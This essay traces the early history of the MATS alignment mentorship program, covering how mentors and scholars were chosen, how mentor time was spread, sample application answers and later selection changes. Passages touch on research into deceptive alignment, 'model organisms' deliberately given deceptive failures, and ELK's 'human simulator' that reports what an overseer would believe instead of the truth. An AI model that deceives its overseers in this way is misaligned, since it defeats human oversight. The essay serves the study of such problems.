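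This way of choosing scholars narrowed the pool. It could reach people far away, since Kidd was studying in Australia, but it excluded capable mathematicians who had never heard of the course and participants who had said little in it. Discussion leaders see how people talk, and a quiet participant may be a better researcher than a fluent one. They are also likely to favour people who find the course's arguments convincing, which is a drawback in a field where researchers don't yet agree on what the problem is.

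Nomination was still the sensible choice for a trial run, because the organisers wanted to find out whether the format worked, and a few strong candidates were enough for that. It would have been much harder to defend once the program had more mentors and millions of dollars to spend. In 2022 the organisers let anyone apply, and by October, according to *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, applicants had to answer "potentially hard" written questions specific to each mentor. This opened the program to people outside the course but shifted much of the work of selection from the program to the applicants.

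## Recruiting mentors and dividing the program into streams

By April 2022 the organisers had recruited five mentors to join Hubinger for the summer: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. In October they announced seventeen mentors for the winter. Barnes, Hubinger, Wentworth and Armstrong were among them. The other thirteen were Alex Turner, Andrew Critch, Dan Hendrycks, Jesse Clifton, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Owain Evans, Quintin Pope, Rebecca Gorman, Richard Ngo, Vanessa Kosoy, Victoria Krakovna and Vivek Hebbar.

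To manage this many mentors, the organisers ran the winter program as concurrent streams. Each stream had its own research agenda and selection questions, and usually a single mentor. Applicants could apply to several streams, and the organisers judged each application separately.

In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda explained why researchers agreed to take part in the program. Many would have mentored people if someone had brought them ten smart candidates, but nobody was doing that. The program found the candidates, then housed and paid them, so mentors only had to choose and supervise them. Nanda also thought mentoring had been good for his own career, because it taught him to lead a team and led to papers. But he suspected he was unusually extroverted, so other researchers may have found it more of a burden.

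### Which mentors took scholars

An announced mentor did not necessarily end up with scholars, but MATS's alumni profiles confirm several pairings, which the table lists. For example, according to his profile, Thomas Larsen worked under Wentworth in the summer and under Soares the following winter.

| Mentor | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Johannes Treutlein | Marius Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland |
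| John Wentworth | Thomas Larsen | – |
| William Saunders | Dane Sherburn (listed under "autumn") | – |
| Nate Soares | – | Thomas Larsen |
| Beth Barnes | – | Aryan Bhatt |
| Neel Nanda | – | Wes Gurnee |

Kosoy also took scholars that winter, and one of them later got a long-term position working on Kosoy's agenda. Turner, Evans and Hendrycks almost certainly also had scholars then, since each wrote a paper with people MATS counts as winter scholars.

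The summer list is harder to reconstruct. MATS says that the seven summer mentors came from organisations including EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, and Aligned AI, a start-up. Gao helped found EleutherAI and Armstrong helped found Aligned AI, so both probably took scholars. Saunders and Mark Xu may have joined the six mentors announced in April. If both did, the list has eight names, one more than MATS counted, so either one of the six took no scholars or MATS left someone out.

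### The argument behind the design

In April 2022 the organisers published a theory of change explaining how the program's activities were supposed to produce more and better alignment research. They believed that supporting many agendas required a mentor for each, because they trusted one-to-one work more than reading alone. Mentors had little time, so the organisers thought they should select scholars strictly and arrange the program around what mentors wanted. Scholars could give back some of that time by working as assistants, and could later develop their own agendas and teach others.

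The organisers called the program "mentor-centered". They would be very flexible about its structure to suit a mentor's preferences, and a mentor could leave at any time.

### Four streams

Hubinger's stream dealt with deceptive alignment, the subject of the pilot. In MATS's 2023–24 description of the stream, *Deceptive Alignment*, Hubinger welcomed projects ranging from very empirical to very theoretical. He suggested building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a failure such as deception so that they can study it, or working out how people could safely use a model that only makes predictions. He described himself as a "low-touch" mentor whose scholars had to work fairly independently, and warned that he would press them to explain how their work made AI more likely to go well.

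Wentworth worked on natural abstractions, the subject of McDougall's distillation in the pilot. In *MATS Models* (2022), Wentworth described dividing the summer scholars into teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who drew out the theorist's ideas by asking for examples and then wrote up the team's work. His reasoning came from information theory. A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of equally likely theories, so narrowing a million theories down to one takes about twenty tests at best (2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000). Wentworth therefore wanted experiments that would show a lot about a system at once, and wanted theory to guide where to look. He used teams because few people are good at both theory and experiment. He called the methods his current best guesses.

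Nanda's subject was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm that a trained network has learned. His favourite example is a small network that he studied himself. It had learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12. Nanda found that the network represented each number *a* as an angle θₐ on a circle and added two numbers by combining their angles, using identities such as

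cos(θₐ + θᵦ) = cos θₐ cos θᵦ − sin θₐ sin θᵦ

The network saw only 113 possible inputs, so it could memorise the sine and cosine of each one and had not learned trigonometry in general. But Nanda had not known the algorithm in advance, and finding it showed that a researcher could recover an algorithm from a network's internals, at least in a very small network.

Kosoy's scholars worked mostly with proofs. Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda" aims to develop a mathematical theory of approximately rational agents with limited computing power, so that researchers can analyse risks and solutions much more precisely. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, the 2023–24 description of the stream, describes the ideal candidate as someone who had already proved difficult original theorems and knew fields such as probability theory, topology and functional analysis. By then, supervision consisted of a weekly one-hour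 group video call, messages and detailed comments on drafts.

### Did many mentors mean many independent bets?

The organisers wanted to "decorrelate failure", so that the agendas would not all fail for the same reason. A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each agenda has a 90% chance of failing, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁶, or 53%, with six agendas and 0.9¹⁷, or 17%, with seventeen. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that they all share a mistake that ruins every one of them. For *n* agendas, the chance of total failure becomes

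0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ

This comes to 67% for six agendas and 42% for seventeen. However many more the organisers add, it never falls below 30%.

The seventeen winter mentors differed a great deal in method, and some thought little of the others' approach. Nanda complained to The Inside View about people who develop elegant theories with toy models and never check them against real language models. Hendrycks asked applicants to summarise essays from the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. One applicant's summary includes the claim that proof-based work is often fruitless in an engineering science like deep learning, which would count against much of the work of Kosoy's scholars. It also includes an argument much like the organisers' own, that the field should spread its efforts as an investor spreads money, while each researcher specialises.

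But the mentors had a lot in common. Soares, Hubinger and Kosoy were all affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation in Berkeley, and Hebbar soon led a team there. Armstrong and Gorman had founded Aligned AI together. Most mentors knew one another's work from the same forums, and nearly all took seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

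That last belief is not much of a problem for the argument, because if it is false, the research was unnecessary but did no great harm. A shared mistake about what future AI systems will be like or how developers will build them would be more dangerous, because every stream could then be preparing for the wrong problem. The organisers were well protected against a flawed method, but adding mentors from the same community did little to protect them against a mistake common to the whole field.

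MATS later tried to deal with this through its choice of mentors. *MATS mentor selection*, by Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd, explains that twelve advisers rated the candidates for winter 2024–25. MATS accepted most of those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to counter possible biases among the advisers. This was sensible, but the advisers included Nanda, who had been a mentor in the winter 2022–23 cohort, and Hobbhahn, who had been a scholar in it. The program had by then helped train some of the people who helped choose its mentors, which makes it harder for outsiders' ideas to enter the program.

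The October 2022 announcement allowed applicants to submit their own research proposals instead of applying to work with a mentor, though the organisers warned that this route would probably be more selective. Kidd later said that the program generally hadn't accepted scholars without a mentor, because a mentor's accumulated knowledge was so useful in training original researchers. The policy was reasonable for teaching people, but it left research agendas without an established supporter little chance of a place, even if they might have diversified the program.

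### One-to-one work

Although the organisers believed in one-to-one work, they told winter applicants to expect only one or two hours of a mentor's time in each 40-hour week. That comes to 8 to 16 hours over eight weeks, or 2.5% to 5% of a scholar's working time. Scholars spent most of the remaining time working alone or with one another.

A small amount of supervision can still help a great deal. An experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to see that a project won't produce useful results, and Nanda said that projects he supervised for two hours a week had led to great research. Larsen said on MATS's front page that the program had more than tripled the speed at which he learned. Otherwise, he said, he would have studied infra-Bayesianism, a part of Kosoy's agenda, alone, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own on which parts of alignment were important. This is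 one person's guess on a page meant to attract applicants, but it shows that a mentor can help a newcomer judge whether a subject is worth studying, which a reading list can't easily do.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from a later cohort. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that scholars rated mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, but only 38% called it the most valuable part of the program. MATS now says alumni report that, years later, their connections with other scholars have affected them most. Neither finding tests the organisers' claim directly, because nobody compared the scholars with similar people who only followed a curriculum. Together, though, they suggest that the organisers underrated what scholars would learn from one another.

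### How much time the mentors gave

With 31 scholars and seven mentors, the summer program had an average of

31 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.4 scholars per mentor

If the summer mentors gave each scholar the one to two hours a week that the organisers advertised for the winter, they spent an average of 4.4 to 8.9 hours a week with scholars, or 35 to 71 hours over the eight weeks in Berkeley. Reading drafts and marking applications would have taken additional time. The upper estimate is about a full working day each week, which is a lot to ask of someone with a research job. In the winter, the average fell to 3.4 scholars per mentor, or 3.4 to 6.8 hours a week.

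Scholars may not have been divided evenly among the mentors. Nanda recalled that Hubinger, early in the program, had agreed to mentor seven people and set aside Fridays for them, which would have allowed about an hour each. Nanda may have been thinking of the pilot, which Kidd says had five scholars, or of the summer. If it was the summer, the other six mentors averaged four scholars each.

Several arrangements let mentors support more scholars in the same amount of time. A group call like Kosoy's took an hour however many people joined. Nanda counted his two hours by project, so two scholars on the same project shared them, and by August 2023 he had nine scholars at once. The organisers also hired technical staff as teaching assistants, and from the winter a Scholar Support team helped scholars who were stuck. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, which Kidd wrote in May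 2023, says scholars could also take problems to this team that they wouldn't take to their mentor. This mattered because the mentor's opinion helped decide whether a scholar received further funding.

Letting mentors leave at any time made them easier to recruit, but scholars risked losing a mentor for whom they might have turned down other work and flown to Berkeley. The division into streams made losing a mentor more serious, since a scholar who had prepared for Kosoy's stream could hardly move to Nanda's mid-program. Scholars could move between closer streams, and Kidd reported that several had changed mentors when their research interests diverged.

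Mentor time was probably the scarcest input in 2022, at least among people the organisers trusted. By winter 2024–25, Filan and Kidd had 87 would-be mentors who wanted a total of 223 scholars, for a program with room for about 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor. The limit was now the size of the program rather than the number of willing mentors. This supports Nanda's view that plenty of researchers would mentor if someone else did the organising, though it doesn't prove the organisers wrong about 2022, because the field had grown and MATS was much better known. MATS accepted fewer than half of the 87, so good mentors may have remained scarcer than willing ones. For summer 2026 it planned on 120 scholars and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, or little more than one scholar per mentor.

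### From assistant to independent researcher

In April 2022 the organisers preferred new scholars to spend their first few months on their mentor's agenda. The research phase lasted only two months, so a scholar who did this might not start independent work until the program was over. By October, mentors would still choose the initial direction, but the organisers now expected scholars by default to develop their own during the program. For the summer 2023 cohort, scholars and mentors would typically choose the direction together from the start, according to *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*.

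Treutlein's summer went much as the organisers had hoped. He first helped with a paper on predictive models, with Hubinger as a lead author, then published a follow-up on a narrower question with other co-authors. In MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, he calls the program a "matchmaker" and says joining Hubinger's projects would have been harder without it. Other scholars moved further from their mentor's work. According to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Hobbhahn was in Hubinger's stream but published on mechanistic interpretability. Hoogland, also under Hubinger, helped start a separate agenda on how networks develop during training.

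These are among the program's best-known alumni, so they may not be typical. Hobbhahn had also done independent alignment research before joining, and may have needed little help to become independent. Still, working under Hubinger didn't stop them from leaving his agenda. His low-touch style probably helped, since he wasn't there most of the week and couldn't direct every step.

By 2023 critics worried that programs like this one would fill the field with people who simply believed their mentors. Kidd answered that scholars should "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn the mentor's view of the problem thoroughly and then judge it for themselves. A month into their time in Berkeley, scholars had to submit a research plan explaining which danger they were addressing and how the project would help. They generally shared an office with their stream, but the organisers tried to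 mix the streams in housing and discussion groups.

One commenter saw a conflict in these aims, arguing that newcomers should start by deferring to experienced people, because relying on one another instead might produce the naive work that the critics feared. Kidd agreed that a field in which nobody learns from experts was the first thing to avoid, and said that the program selected scholars partly for their ability to absorb a mentor's views. Discussions among peers were meant to prevent the opposite failure, too much deference. It seems right to learn a mentor's views before questioning them, since people can't usefully reject an agenda until they understand it, but two months is a short time to do both.

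Hebbar is the clearest early example of a scholar who became a mentor. He was probably one of the five pilot scholars, and the organisers announced him as a mentor about a year after the pilot began. By May 2023 Kidd also listed Hebbar's team at MIRI among three new teams or organisations that alumni had started. One former scholar among seventeen mentors was a small number, but the organisers could hardly have expected more so soon.

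### From theory towards experiments

The pilot was entirely theoretical, but theory became one approach among several as the program grew. The mentors who joined for the winter included Soares, Kosoy and Critch, who had worked on the mathematical foundations of agents, and Nanda, Evans and Hendrycks, who ran experiments on neural networks.

The published papers suggest a stronger shift. MATS features eight papers on its page about the winter cohort, and seven are mainly experimental, on subjects such as steering a language model's output and detecting its lies. The eighth is a mathematical paper about how to reward honest predictions. The list exaggerates the change, because at least one of the papers came out of the summer 2023 cohort and theorists in this field often publish on forums rather than in papers.

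Some of the shift toward experiments happened within streams. Wentworth paired theorists with experimentalists in summer 2022, and Hubinger, who had supervised only theory in the pilot, later recommended experiments with model organisms. Experiments also suited the eight-week format, because a scholar can train a network, look at the result and try again in that time, whereas an attempt at a proof may yield nothing by the deadline.

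The list of mentors changed more slowly. Five of the seventeen people announced for winter 2022–23 were also on the list in *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*: Clifton, Evans, Hubinger, Nanda and Turner. Most of the others on the new list were experimentalists. Kosoy joined too late for the original announcement. A year later, six of MATS's 38 accepted mentors worked on "agency", a category that covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and learning human values. By 2026, theory was one of seven tracks.

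Experimental agendas can also disappoint. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda has become more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024 and now prefers more practical uses of the same tools, such as monitoring models for harmful behaviour. About 50 scholars have trained under him. Many more people would have had to change direction with him if the organisers had put everyone in the most popular stream of the time.

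## Selecting scholars with questions written by mentors

Anyone could apply to the summer 2022 program, but applicants had to answer questions written by their chosen mentor. The organisers had asked each mentor for questions that would be enough to identify people the mentor would be happy to supervise. Applicants could apply to several mentors if they answered each one's questions. The winter program worked the same way, with streams in place of individual mentors.

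The organisers asked for slightly more from their ideal applicant for the winter cohort. In April they had asked for technical research experience and a strong motivation to work on alignment. In October, in *SERI MATS Program*, they wanted the experience to be "ideally at a postgraduate level" and the applicant to be motivated particularly by longtermist reasons. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a moral priority, so they consider human extinction especially bad because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

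The preference for postgraduates made sense, since mentors had little time and doctoral students have usually learned what to do when a project stalls. The preference for longtermists is harder to defend, because a person can want to prevent an AI catastrophe for the sake of people alive today, and that motive doesn't affect the quality of their proofs or experiments. Neither preference was a strict requirement, and the organisers encouraged people who didn't fit the profile to apply, saying that several past scholars had not expected to get in.

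Both rounds moved quickly. For the summer, the organisers planned to announce decisions on 27 May, five days after the extended deadline, and to start the online training on 6 June. For the winter, they released the questions on 24 September, closed applications on 24 October and planned to decide by 2 November, five days before training began. They announced the winter program on LessWrong only on 8 October, so anyone who learned of it there had 16 days to answer questions that the organisers called quite hard.

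The organisers judged each winter application on the written answers and the applicant's earlier research. They advised that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones.

### Daniel Paleka's application

Daniel Paleka won a place in the summer cohort and published the application at the end of May 2022, partly to help future applicants get over their anxiety about writing. Paleka had answered questions from Alex Gray, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong quickly, in a single pass, and left the answers almost unedited. Footnotes added for publication point out several weak spots.

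Gray asked applicants to choose a risk that future language models might pose, explain why it mattered, and show how to produce the failure in an existing model such as GPT-2. They also had to design a way to measure progress, say how they would spend an imaginary $10,000 on useful data, and propose a technique that would improve the measurement.

Paleka imagined a safety method in which a model describes its own "thoughts" in plain language at each stage of its computation, and a second model checks the descriptions for signs of harm. Even if the descriptions were honest, the checker might miss a harmful thought in unfamiliar wording. Paleka therefore proposed measuring how many different ways a language model can express the same meaning. The $10,000 would pay people $15 an hour to rephrase a few thousand sentences in every possible way.

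That budget buys about 667 hours. For 3,000 sentences, it leaves

667 × 60 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 13 minutes per sentence

which is very little time to list every way of saying something. Paleka saw the difficulty and suggested that a language model could propose the rephrasings for people to accept or reject. The answer also admitted that a better score would only show whether the risk was important, without removing it. Gray could learn from this that Paleka was able to turn a vague worry into an experiment with a price, and was honest about what the experiment would achieve. The weakest passage claimed that the risk, if widely recognised, might make researchers give up on this kind of interpretability and so make catastrophe more likely. Paleka later called this a stretch and blamed the deadline.

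Gao's questions concerned eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond and people watch through a camera that a thief could fool. A "direct translator" reports what the AI knows about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers whenever the camera can be trusted, so training on those cases can't distinguish them.

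Gao had written a post arguing that a solution that works even in the worst case must start from a finite set of candidate models, and asked what this would imply. Paleka imagined the developers ranking all possible models by complexity, keeping those below some limit, and asking questions until only one candidate still answered correctly. If the direct translator were too complex to be in the set, the developers might eliminate every candidate, or one human simulator might survive by chance and they would mistake it for the direct translator.

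This is clear reasoning, but according to a footnote, part of it closely resembles Gao's own post. A mentor reading such an answer has to decide whether the applicant worked out the point or repeated it. Paleka's answer to another of Gao's questions showed more original thinking. Paleka argued that developers couldn't simply penalise models whose internals resemble a human simulator's, because very different sets of parameters can compute the same function, and checking whether two networks do so is probably intractable. Paleka then invited Gao to disagree. After applying, Paleka found that the intractability, which had seemed an established fact, was apparently still an open question. An interviewer could have asked about the claim on the spot, but Gao could see from the written answer only that Paleka was confident in it.

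Armstrong set a mathematical problem in which the applicant has labelled photographs of huskies and lions, a large set of unlabelled images, and several programs (classifiers) that can already tell the two animals apart. Applicants had about 500 words to define a new classifier that also gets the labelled pictures right but relies on different features. If all the huskies were in snow, for instance, one classifier might rely on the animal and another on the background, and both would score perfectly. Applicants then had another 500 words to explain how to train the new classifier.

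A simple solution would train the new classifier *Cₙ* to minimise

(errors on the labelled pictures) + λ Σᵢ corr(*Cₙ*, *Cᵢ*)²

where corr is the correlation between the new classifier's scores and an old one's on the unlabelled images, and λ sets how much this counts. This needs only the old classifiers' outputs, and a developer can train a network on it. But if the unlabelled images include huskies and lions, two accurate classifiers will agree because both are right, and the formula will penalise them for it. A mentor would learn a lot from whether an applicant noticed this.

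Paleka's own solution used different mathematics to keep the argument short and rigorous, and Paleka later doubted that it would work for the features of language models. Armstrong had told applicants that there wasn't necessarily a standard answer. The question therefore tested whether they could make a loose idea precise, which is much of the work in alignment theory. It required almost no knowledge of Armstrong's writing.

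### Contest problems for the winter

Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares, who shared a winter stream, set questions they described as "basically research questions". *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* (2022), a post that reproduced the questions on the day applications were due, also recommended them to people who weren't applying. Applicants had to attempt at least one of two main problems, and MIRI offered prizes, probably of about $5,000, for excellent answers.

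One problem asked applicants to choose an existing alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI, then describe the training in detail. They had to test the proposal against two or three arguments from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. A typical full answer would come to 900 to 1,150 words, with about 250 for each argument, 200 for a suggested repair and an optional 200 for an overall judgement.

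The alternative was to design an AI that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible, using a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Both assumptions make alignment easier, since diamond is much simpler to define than human values and the designer can search through any number of plans. The remaining difficulty is making the AI pursue actual diamond instead of, say, a sensor reading that usually indicates diamond. Hebbar and Soares wanted detailed pseudocode (a program outline in near-ordinary language) because a verbal description can hide the hardest part. They also asked for failed ideas and every difficulty applicants had noticed, which showed more of their thinking than a polished essay would.

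Two further questions were optional. One required 10 to 100 pages of reading and asked for a short summary of a research agenda. It was meant mainly to find good distillers. The other asked for an analysis of a single point in the debate over Yudkowsky's arguments.

The post's author admired how the exercises pushed people towards central problems and their own ideas. A member of Hebbar's team who had helped with the exercises was more cautious, pointing out that readers needed a reason to prefer them to other mentors' questions. Nobody seems to have compared how well the different sets of questions predicted research performance.

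### The research sprint

Good answers got summer applicants into the online training and then the two-week research sprint with a mentor. They would move on to Berkeley only after the sprint, "assuming all goes well". During the sprint, the mentor could learn things that weren't evident from Paleka's answers, such as whether a scholar took advice or kept working after an idea had failed. Scholars could also find out that they didn't like the mentor or the subject.

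LessWrong's list of posts connected with the program includes nine from 15 to 19 July 2022, by eight authors. The sprint ended on 15 July, so most of these were probably sprint projects. They include a distillation of one of Hubinger's ideas and two posts on ELK, which suggests that at least some mentors kept the pilot's practice of judging people by a finished piece of writing. The organisers don't appear to have published how many scholars they turned away after the sprint, so it is unclear whether the sprint was mainly a test or an introduction.

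### Rejecting strong applicants to keep out weak ones

In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organisers wrote, "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant." Their reason was that mentor time was scarce. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 200 people apply and 40 of them are strong. A lenient test that passes 80% of the strong applicants and 30% of the weak ones would pass 32 strong and 48 weak applicants. A strict test that passes 40% of the strong applicants and 5% of the weak ones would pass 16 strong and 8 weak applicants.

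| Test | Strong admitted | Weak admitted | Strong share of those admitted | Strong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 32 | 48 | 40% | 8 |
| Strict | 16 | 8 | 67% | 24 |

Suppose the mentors can spare a total of 48 hours a week. Under the strict test, each of the 24 scholars gets two hours, and the strong ones get 32 hours in total. Under the lenient test, each of the 80 scholars gets 36 minutes, and twice as many strong scholars share only about 19 hours. If scholars need substantial supervision to do anything useful, the strict test is better.

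It is less clearly better if scholars can manage with little supervision. Moving from the strict test to the lenient one adds 16 strong scholars and 40 weak ones. If each strong scholar adds a benefit *B* and each weak one imposes a cost *C*, the lenient test is better when

16*B* > 40*C*, or *B* > 2.5*C*

If admitting a weak scholar does at least as much harm as admitting a strong one does good, as the organisers' rule implies, then the strict test is much better. But a few people often account for much of a young field's progress. If one of the 24 strong applicants whom the strict test rejects would have started a new line of research, the loss could outweigh many wasted hours of supervision. Organisers who learn only from visible mistakes are also likely to become too strict, because mentors soon notice a weak scholar but nobody sees the good papers a rejected applicant would have written.

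The organisers could use the sprint to admit more people at first and decide later whom to keep. Suppose it passed 80% of strong scholars and 20% of weak ones. If it followed the lenient test, about 26 strong and 10 weak scholars would remain, compared with 13 strong and 2 weak if it followed the strict one. But the organisers paid $6,000 per scholar for the training and sprint, so admitting 80 people would cost $480,000, compared with $144,000 for 24. They were also short of mentors, and would need enough for all 80 people during the sprint.

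In practice, the summer selection was less severe than the rule suggests. A MATS organiser later put the acceptance rate at 33%. If the 31 scholars were the people accepted, that means about 94 applicants:

31 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 94

The organisers accepted more people than this if some left before the Berkeley phase. Neither the number of applicants nor the acceptance rate for winter 2022–23 seems to be public.

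An acceptance rate of one in three is closer to that of the hypothetical lenient test (40%) than to that of the strict one (12%). The questions may explain this, because people who couldn't answer them, or didn't want to spend several evenings trying, had already dropped out. Difficult questions also deter some strong applicants, particularly those with a job or other offers.

Someone wrongly rejected could apply again. The best figures come from the much larger summer 2026 round, in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* In that round, 15.2% of returning applicants were ranked by at least one stream as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some of the returning applicants had probably been good enough the first time, though others had improved since, and people with little hope are less likely to try again. A rejection was a bigger setback in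 2022 than it is now, because there were few other programs to apply to.

### What mentors came to value

Akash Wasil, a contractor for the program, interviewed seven current or former mentors about the scholars they had supervised in 2022, asking who had been most promising and what the others had lacked. The mentors' answers had little to do with brilliance and were published in February 2023 as *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers*.

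Mentors valued scholars who stayed energetic and curious when their first one or two ideas failed. They also valued scholars who knew what to do when stuck, such as emailing a researcher, reading something related or asking another scholar. Many scholars wasted time trying to work everything out alone. Mentors wanted scholars to understand in detail how AI could go wrong and, especially for work on language models, to have practical machine learning skill. Some wished scholars could explain their progress and problems more concisely, because a confused account could use up most of a short meeting.

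Wasil had been a doctoral student in clinical psychology and worried about steering mentors towards motivation and mental health. But mentors often raised those subjects in their first three points even when the question was very open.

One commenter suggested that mentors might avoid saying that their best scholars were simply smarter. Wasil had listened for polite substitutes, such as "better judgment", but rarely heard them. Another commenter, who had supervised machine learning researchers for about eight years, would almost always choose someone in the top tenth on two or three of these skills over someone with a world-class mathematics olympiad result who was only moderately good at them.

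Another reason for caution is that the mentors were comparing people who had already passed a difficult written test. If nearly all of them could reason well, reasoning would explain little about which scholars did best, even if it mattered a great deal among applicants as a whole. The interviews are therefore a better guide to what the program should teach than to whom it should admit. They do show that the selection questions left out a lot. An essay can show how well someone understands AI risk and how clearly they write, but it gives almost no evidence of whether they will ask for help when a project is failing.

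### Whom the questions favoured

The organisers paid participants in the pilot's trial, but they did not pay applicants to answer the 2022 questions, and MIRI's prizes could compensate only a few. Someone who applied to three streams might read a hundred pages and write several thousand words, with a good chance of getting no offer. This was easier for students with a free week than for people with full-time jobs or children.

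Applicants who already followed a mentor's writing had another advantage. Gao asked about Gao's own post, and one of Hebbar and Soares's main problems started from Yudkowsky's arguments. In a sense this was fair, because the texts were free online and a scholar who disliked reading them would probably dislike the stream. But the organisers also wanted to reach capable people who had been kept out of the field by a lack of contacts or money. One example would be a good physicist who had finished an introductory course but never read the forums, and who would have found Armstrong's problem much more approachable than Gao's.

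Most streams had a single mentor, so one person's taste could decide an application. Mentors also had little time. If 94 summer applicants had each answered two sets of questions, the six announced mentors would have had to judge about 31 sets each in five days, which would take some 16 hours at half an hour a set. The organisers may have done part of this work.

Applying to several streams gave people some protection against one mentor's bad judgement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong applicant has a 40% chance with each mentor and the mentors judge independently. With three applications the chance of at least one offer is

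1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

A weak applicant with a 5% chance on each of three applications has about a 14% chance of being accepted at least once. Separate assessment can therefore let in many strong applicants whom a single assessment would have rejected, with a modest increase in weak ones, but it mainly helps strong applicants who have time to write three good applications.

Later evidence suggests that no version of the process could have been very accurate. MATS (2026) analysed applications and mentors' evaluations from several later cohorts. In the three cohorts with reported figures, everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. These figures understate how well applications separate good applicants from bad ones, because mentors rated only the applicants who were accepted. The ratings are also a rough measure, since mentors tended to give a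 scholar similar marks for everything. Even so, small differences between two applications probably meant very little.

### How selection has changed

Applications for summer 2023 still depended mainly on answers to mentors' questions and relevant research experience, according to *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*. A year later, written answers seem to have counted for less. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, mic (2024) described a round with 40 mentors in which interviews mostly determined who was selected. MATS had rejected mic in earlier rounds, but this time mic got twelve interviews and five offers, then took another opportunity. Many of the interviews involved thinking up research ideas on the spot. mic concluded that having done more exciting AI safety research would probably have helped more in the earlier rounds than applying to more mentors. This is one unusually successful applicant's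 impression, and it didn't apply to every stream. Neel Nanda held no interviews and relied heavily on a work task.

Nanda's task now takes about ten hours. Applicants investigate a problem in mechanistic interpretability and report what they find, and they may use AI tools. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that this was roughly MATS's favourite kind of evaluation because it comes as close as possible to actual research. The 2022 questions had the same aim, but unlike a finished investigation, an essay about a possible experiment gives a mentor no results to check. Kidd also thought that an unsuccessful applicant would at least have a project to show other employers.

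MATS has partly addressed the problem of unpaid work by starting with a short form. For summer 2026, the general application took one to two hours, according to *Applying to MATS*, and only applicants who passed it faced reference checks, coding tests, work tests or interviews. MATS had come to need a filter like this because about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places.

A language model screened the applications for that round, and for applicants to the experimental track MATS then calculated a score:

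score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.60 if an applicant's earlier research was far from the work of their chosen streams. A mathematician new to the field could have done well on Armstrong's question in 2022 but would have struggled with this formula, though theory had its own track. About 600 people then applied to particular streams. The language model recommended whether each stream should advance each applicant, but the streams made their own rankings, as MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* explains. Applicants may not use a language model to write any of their answers unless a form or test allows it.

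In three cohorts, MATS found that a standard coding test predicted who would be admitted but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of those people. Its analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. It also found that mentors' ratings had hardly changed over four cohorts, even though competition for places had become much tougher.

Kidd put the latest acceptance rate at 4% to 5% of all applicants, or about 7% of those who completed the process. A lower rate does not prove that the scholars are better. One critic, who recruits for Lightcone Infrastructure, thinks the typical participant has become worse, and said that half of recent scholars could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence. A MATS organiser rejected that claim and said that scholars' technical ability had consistently risen, but agreed that more mentors now want skill in carrying out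 research and care less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. The two partly disagree about what makes a good scholar.

The biggest change for newcomers is what they need to have done before applying. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says prior AI safety experience is not required. But the host of The Cognitive Revolution, introducing the interview with Kidd, called some tangible research output a requirement "for practical purposes", and Kidd said the most important signals were good research, a finished product and a strong reference. In 2022 a physicist could get in with physics research and a few good essays on alignment. Kidd now suggests applicants think of MATS as something like a postdoctoral position, and recommends building independent projects and trying the many other training programs that have appeared since.

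## Training scholars and housing them in Berkeley

Scholars who got past the selection questions first trained part-time from home for several weeks. In summer 2022 they spent four weeks on reading and online discussion, at about ten hours a week, followed by the research sprint. For the winter, the organisers planned six weeks at 10 to 20 hours a week. In *SERI MATS Program* they promised new teaching material, including an advanced alignment curriculum, reading lists for each mentor, and workshops on rationality and on building models of a problem. They also mentioned an online research sprint but gave no separate dates for it.

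Forty hours is enough to read about a research agenda but leaves little time to practise research. The winter training was longer, and John Wentworth used the extra time for a series of practical workshops, most of which anyone could repeat at home.

### Wentworth's workshops

Wentworth's stream met four days a week for six weeks in Gather Town, an online meeting space. Most workshops lasted about an hour, and a few lasted two. He gave almost no lectures. He wanted scholars to be able to find new research directions by themselves, so he had them practise separate parts of research, such as criticising a plan, designing a measurement or defining a vague idea.

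In the first week, scholars paired up to find something about alignment they disagreed on, talked for ten minutes, then changed partners and had to find a new disagreement. One participant noticed that they had hardly any views of their own about alignment.

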